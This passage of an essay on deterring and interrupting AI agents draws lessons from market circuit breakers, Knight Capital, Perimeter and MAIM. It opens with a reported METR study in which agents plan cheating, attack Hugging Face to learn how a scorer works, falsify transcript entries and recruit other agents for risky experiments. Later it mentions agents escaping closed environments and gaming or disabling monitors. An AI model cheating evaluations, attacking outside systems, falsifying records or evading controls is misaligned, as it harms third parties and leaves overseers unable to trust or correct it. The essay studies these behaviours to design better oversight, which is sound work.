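None of these incidents is a clear case of failed deterrence. Deterrence fails when someone makes a threat that the other side understands but disregards. Nobody has shown that any of the agents considered what people might do to them. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway, but this does not show that they expected a penalty.

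The agents' instructions did warn that they would fail if they used any approach other than exploiting a particular weakness in the target program. Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. Their written reasoning shows that they avoided simply submitting it because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them.

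According to METR, OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have had a perfect score on the first day. Their belief that they would be caught seems to have kept them from the simplest form of cheating for the rest of the week. This fits the earlier point that deterrence depends on how likely the challenger thinks punishment is, even when the true chance is zero.

The expected penalty also redirected the agents' efforts. They spent days trying to make a cheat look legitimate, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. (Hugging Face believed they wanted the answers, but METR had access to the agents' reasoning.) Because the penalty covered only cheating that the scorer could see, it gave them a strong reason to interfere with the evidence and didn't discourage them from attacking another company's computers. Altman's challengers similarly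 look for a way around a red line.

About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contain falsified entries. The ones it found were small tests and easy to spot, and in the cases it saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people. But human investigators rely on the same kinds of records. An agent that learned to alter them thoroughly would make people less likely to attribute its acts correctly. The probability of correct attribution is the first of the three that make up the probability of punishment.

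Agents that had already seen a forbidden answer expected to fail whatever they did next. Other agents sought them out for risky experiments, including some likely to ruin the volunteer's attempt at the test. One recruiter argued that the agent it approached had no score left to lose and could save hundreds of others. In the earlier calculation, a threat stops working when the AI expects to lose as much by doing nothing, and these agents reasoned the same way about failing.

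This evidence is suggestive at best. METR could not rerun the test without the warning to see whether the agents would have cheated more openly, because OpenAI had restricted access to the model. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to find and summarise much of the agents' reasoning, and worries that it often interpreted that reasoning in the agents' favour.

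## Automatic responses and enforced delays

People who are too slow to interrupt an AI can set up an automatic response, which is fixed in advance and takes effect without a new human decision. They can also act against an earlier step, before the harm becomes impossible to undo, or make the AI's act take longer. Financial exchanges, where computers have for decades traded faster than people can follow, use both automatic responses and enforced delays.

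### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in under half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulate American futures and share trading. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its executive summary.

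The trouble began when a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

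| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The price of the contracts falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-speed firms trade 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard pauses trading in the contracts for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
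| 2:45–3:00 | Many individual shares keep falling, and some trade at a penny |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their normal prices |

The pause took effect without anyone first having to work out what was wrong. It didn't stop the original seller, whose program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose. According to the regulators' staff, selling pressure eased during the five seconds and more buyers came forward. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, says the pause gave traders the chance to enter, change or cancel orders. The timing supports this explanation, but CME Group was praising its own safeguard, and we can't know what would have happened without the pause.

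Automatic pauses had a much worse effect on individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. The staff had to consider whether the data were wrong and whether the exchanges might cancel trades, and some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Many firms withdrew from the market. Sell orders kept arriving when there were almost no buyers, so shares in large companies traded at a penny. The futures exchange had stopped trading for everyone at once, but when individual firms stopped, the rest of the market carried on with fewer buyers.

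That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their level at 2:40. People could reverse these machine-speed trades hours later because the exchanges had complete records and authority over both sides of each trade. If an AI took something outside its operators' control, they would lack that authority and perhaps the records.

### Safeguards after the crash

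Exchanges first responded by pausing trading in any share whose price moved too sharply, as the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) recounts. A mistaken trade could set off such a pause, according to the law firm Cooley's article *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*. The replacement, limit up-limit down, blocks trades outside a band of acceptable prices and pauses trading for five minutes only if trading within the band is impossible for more than 15 seconds.

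An older safeguard, in place since 1988, was meant to halt the whole market in a crash, but it did not take effect in 2010. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reports that regulators lowered its first threshold from a 10% fall to 7% and shortened its temporary halts from between 30 minutes and two hours to 15 minutes. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Nazareth, 2012) reports that the SEC approved these changes and limit up-limit down on 31 May 2012.

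Choosing the length of a pause is difficult. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Safeguards can also cause trouble when they stop trading in one market but not in a related one. On 24 August 2015, they kept nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Investors could still trade the funds themselves, and 19% of the funds fell by 20% or more. Buyers presumably struggled to tell what a fund was worth while so many of the shares it held had no current price.

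The selling program in 2010 was not trying to avoid the safeguards, but an AI that knew the threshold for a pause might stay just below it, much as states look for gaps in a red line. It might also trigger pauses on purpose if stopping everyone else's work would help it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost control of its software on 1 August 2012. Knight had updated the program that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of eight servers. The old code on that server no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending new ones. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades, or almost 1,500 a second. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million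 for each minute of the fault.

Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind because there were so many trades. The system kept trading while technicians searched for the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the same fault there. The SEC criticises Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

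The positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop the trading. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion in total. If they had grown at a steady rate, an automatic cut-off at $2 million would have stopped the trading within a second, without anyone having to identify the cause.

Much slower precautions could also have worked. Knight installed the new code over several days, and the SEC thinks a simple check by a second technician could have revealed the missed server. On the morning of the failure, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about the error, starting an hour and a half before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The fault caused losses at machine speed only once trading began, so people had plenty of time to find it before then.

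Regulators had already approved limit up-limit down two months before Knight's loss, but exchanges had not yet introduced it. The SEC found that Knight had broken an existing rule requiring brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. In the settlement, Knight agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including whether exceeding a limit would automatically block further orders.

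### Perimeter and the 1983 false alarm

Stopping a program by mistake may lose a firm some business, but an automatic response that harms someone else can be much more dangerous. In the 1980s Soviet leaders feared that an American nuclear strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation, so they built Perimeter, a system that could launch the surviving missiles without them.

Accounts published after the Cold War differ on details but broadly agree on how the Soviet Perimeter system worked. Soviet leaders could activate it during a crisis. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, it gave launch authority to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to missiles across the country. Perimeter was only partly automatic because the officers still had to fire those rockets.

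Full automation would remove any doubt about whether the defender still wanted to respond. In the earlier calculation, a defender who wanted to respond only 40% of the time had a 32.4% chance of punishing an act. Automating the response raises the 40% to 100%, and the chance of punishment to 81%. But the machine can deter the other side only if they know about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it can have done little to deter the United States. Some people familiar with the system later argued that its real benefit was to let leaders wait when they doubted a warning, knowing that their deaths would not prevent retaliation.

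Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm, because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles and because ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later found that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

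Petrov did not have the authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But a fully automatic system that relied on the satellites would have retaliated against an attack that had not happened. Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s, would not have reacted to such a warning alone, because it required signs of nuclear explosions. That made mistaken retaliation less likely, but Perimeter could respond only after the Soviet Union had been hit.

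### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 10,000, and the detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one. Over a million days, there would be about 100 attacks, and the detector would catch 99 of them. The other 999,900 days would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9% of the alarms (99 of roughly 1,099) would be genuine.

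| Chance of an attack each day | Attacks detected | False alarms on quiet days | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 0.1% | 91% |

Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are genuine far more than catching almost every attack does. One way to reduce them is to require two detectors to agree. If each has the original error rates and their errors are independent, 99% of joint alarms are genuine, and the pair still catches 98% of attacks. Petrov had a second detector in the ground radar, but it could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, so waiting for it used up some of the little time available. The errors also may not be independent, since two AI monitors with similar training could misread the same harmless act in the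 same way.

Whether to respond automatically also depends on the harm a mistaken response would do. When 9% of alarms are genuine, there are about ten false alarms for each real one, so an automatic response is worthwhile, on average, only if it prevents more than ten times as much harm in a real attack as it causes in a false alarm. A five-second pause in trading could easily meet this condition, but nuclear retaliation could not, because a mistaken launch would start the war it was supposed to deter.

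Developers might therefore let a machine suspend an AI agent but leave permanent shutdown to people. This would also give a well-behaved agent less reason to escape. If a detector wrongly accuses such an agent on 0.1% of days, the agent has a 63% chance of at least one false accusation in 1,000 days. It would have much more to fear if each accusation led to permanent shutdown than if it led to a short suspension followed by a fair investigation.

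The last row of the table may describe AI agents better than the first does. OpenAI's agents broke out of closed environments several times in eight weeks, so an alarm about a similar test would be much more likely to be genuine than a warning of nuclear war would be.

### Sabotage before completion

Defenders can also gain time by responding to preparations for an act rather than to the act itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this idea to states racing to build a superintelligence. They expect that if a state sought to dominate its rivals this way, the rivals would sabotage its project before it was finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

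They argue that if the project succeeded, the state would either lose control of its superintelligence, endangering everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. In either case, rivals that waited might have no way left to respond. Rivals would therefore act earlier, starting with espionage and moving on, if necessary, to covert interference with the AI's training, open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. A state that expected this might decide not to race.

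MAIM is meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence too soon, so it is supposed to deter governments, which have expensive data centres and much else to lose, rather than the superintelligence itself. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that it relies on pre-emption, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. They also say it can work even if the victim never finds out who sabotaged the project, since the prospect of sabotage is enough to discourage a race.

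Hendrycks and colleagues see an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research entirely on their own and design their successors, as especially dangerous. If this made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on how they would escalate, to build data centres far from cities and to open AI projects to inspection.

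### Would rivals notice in time?

A rival can sabotage a project before completion only if it knows how far the project has got. An earlier proposal had the same requirement. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that this approach assumes people can detect dangerous progress and stop it before it leads to smarter-than-human AI.

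Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could probably follow technical developments in American AI projects, because the projects' security is unlikely to be good enough to prevent it. Predicting where those developments will lead would be much harder. A breakthrough could also take China by surprise, though Delaney considers this unlikely given how steady progress has been.

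Mistakes in the other direction could be more dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine a state wrongly believing that a rival is training its most advanced AI in a particular data centre. If the rival had protected its projects against hackers and saboteurs, missiles might be the only way left to threaten them, and firing them could lead to nuclear war. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney warn that the rules of such a confrontation would be far less clear than in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

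Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce the danger. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that MAIM creates the risk of war, but it doesn't show that a state could identify the right project early enough. A state that planned to dominate its rivals would also have a strong reason to keep inspectors out.

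Hendrycks and Khoja summarise an objection from David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI critique. He argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. They answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if it turned out to be faster.

The earlier condition for interrupting an act also applies here, but over a much longer timescale. Suppose a rival needs two months to discover a recursion, one to decide what to do and one to carry out the sabotage. It could stop a recursion that took six months but not one that took three weeks. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the projections, states might well have enough time. But that time runs from the start of the recursion, which may be hard to identify. Delaney points out that AI could take over research gradually, and that a state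 could use salami tactics by slowly adding computing power.

Hendrycks and Khoja think red lines can deter without being precise. The United States has not said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would lead to nuclear retaliation, and they note that no rival seems eager to test this. An early, limited act of sabotage could also show a rival that it had gone too far. Ambiguity probably deters a sudden attack better than gradual progress, in which each step can seem too small to cross the line.

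### Does losing the project deter?

Even well-timed sabotage might not discourage a state from trying. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a team led by the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman argues that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. The state may therefore see little reason to stop. As noted earlier, denial deters poorly when a failed attempt involves no loss.

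Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and would face harsher action if it ignored the early sabotage. This makes failure worse for that state, which partly answers the objection. But much of the deterrence would then come from the danger of escalation, which the state threatening sabotage would share.

Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that MAIM will delay American AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three probabilities: a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down in response. The estimate depends on one researcher's judgement of each probability.

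Developers can set earlier limits for their own AI systems without making military threats. They could suspend an agent when it seeks access it doesn't need, before it uses that access to do harm. An earlier limit gives people more time to respond, but it also catches more harmless behaviour, because many preparations for theft look like ordinary work. The response to an early sign therefore needs to be mild enough to use often.

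### Waiting periods

Making an act take longer gives people the same extra time even if they didn't predict it. Banks have used time locks on vaults since the nineteenth century. A robber can threaten the manager, but the manager cannot open the vault before the set time, so the robber would have to wait and risk arrest.

A waiting period changes the earlier condition for interruption to:

detection time + decision time + action time < duration of the act + waiting period

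Operators who need 45 minutes to respond cannot stop an agent that deletes backups in two seconds. If the system holds every such deletion for an hour, they have 15 minutes to spare, even if the agent becomes a thousand times faster. Cancelling a pending request also harms the operators much less than shutting down a site afterwards, so an agent has more reason to expect them to cancel.

The waiting period doesn't help if nobody looks at the request, or if people look and decide to carry on, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026. Agents may also find a way around the delay, so it has to apply to something they don't control. For example, delaying requests to copy data out of a system would not help if an agent could send the data by another route.

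### Human approval

Requiring a person's approval is stricter than a waiting period, because the act cannot go ahead if nobody responds. When two officers must both turn their keys to launch a missile, the second officer has this role, as would the second technician that Knight lacked. A person approving an AI agent's request should have enough independent information to judge it, since the agent's explanation could be deliberately misleading.

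An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, warns that such approval can become a formality. If an AI does work that a person can't repeat or check fast enough, the person ends up signing whatever it recommends. The article's clearest example, which doesn't involve AI, is Microsoft's use of American "digital escorts" to meet Pentagon rules. The escorts entered changes to government systems on behalf of engineers in China, and many did not understand the changes. The process was slower than letting the engineers work directly but added little protection.

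Careful review is more feasible when only the most important actions need approval. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing every action would take 833 hours a day, which would require more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. If only 20 of the actions were impossible or impractical to undo, one person could review those in under two hours.

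Somebody still has to decide which actions belong on the list, and a harmless-looking action can make a serious one possible. Several small changes to access rights might each be easy to reverse but together let an agent disable its monitors. Operators could treat any change to the monitors or the off switch as irreversible, even when a technician could undo it, because they might not notice the change until it was too late to reverse.

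The risk of delay also depends on how quickly the other side acts. According to an industry tracker cited in a Cipher Brief article, the average time between the disclosure of a software weakness and the first known attack that uses it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A company that waits a week for someone to approve a repair may therefore be attacked in the meantime. The article proposes treating reversible and irreversible actions differently, and allows more automation when a repair affects only an isolated system.

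A company could apply the same distinction to defence against AI agents. It could let a machine disconnect a suspicious server at once, because people can reconnect it if the alarm proves false. But it could make the machine wait for a person's approval before wiping the server, because wiping it might destroy the records investigators need to identify who was responsible.
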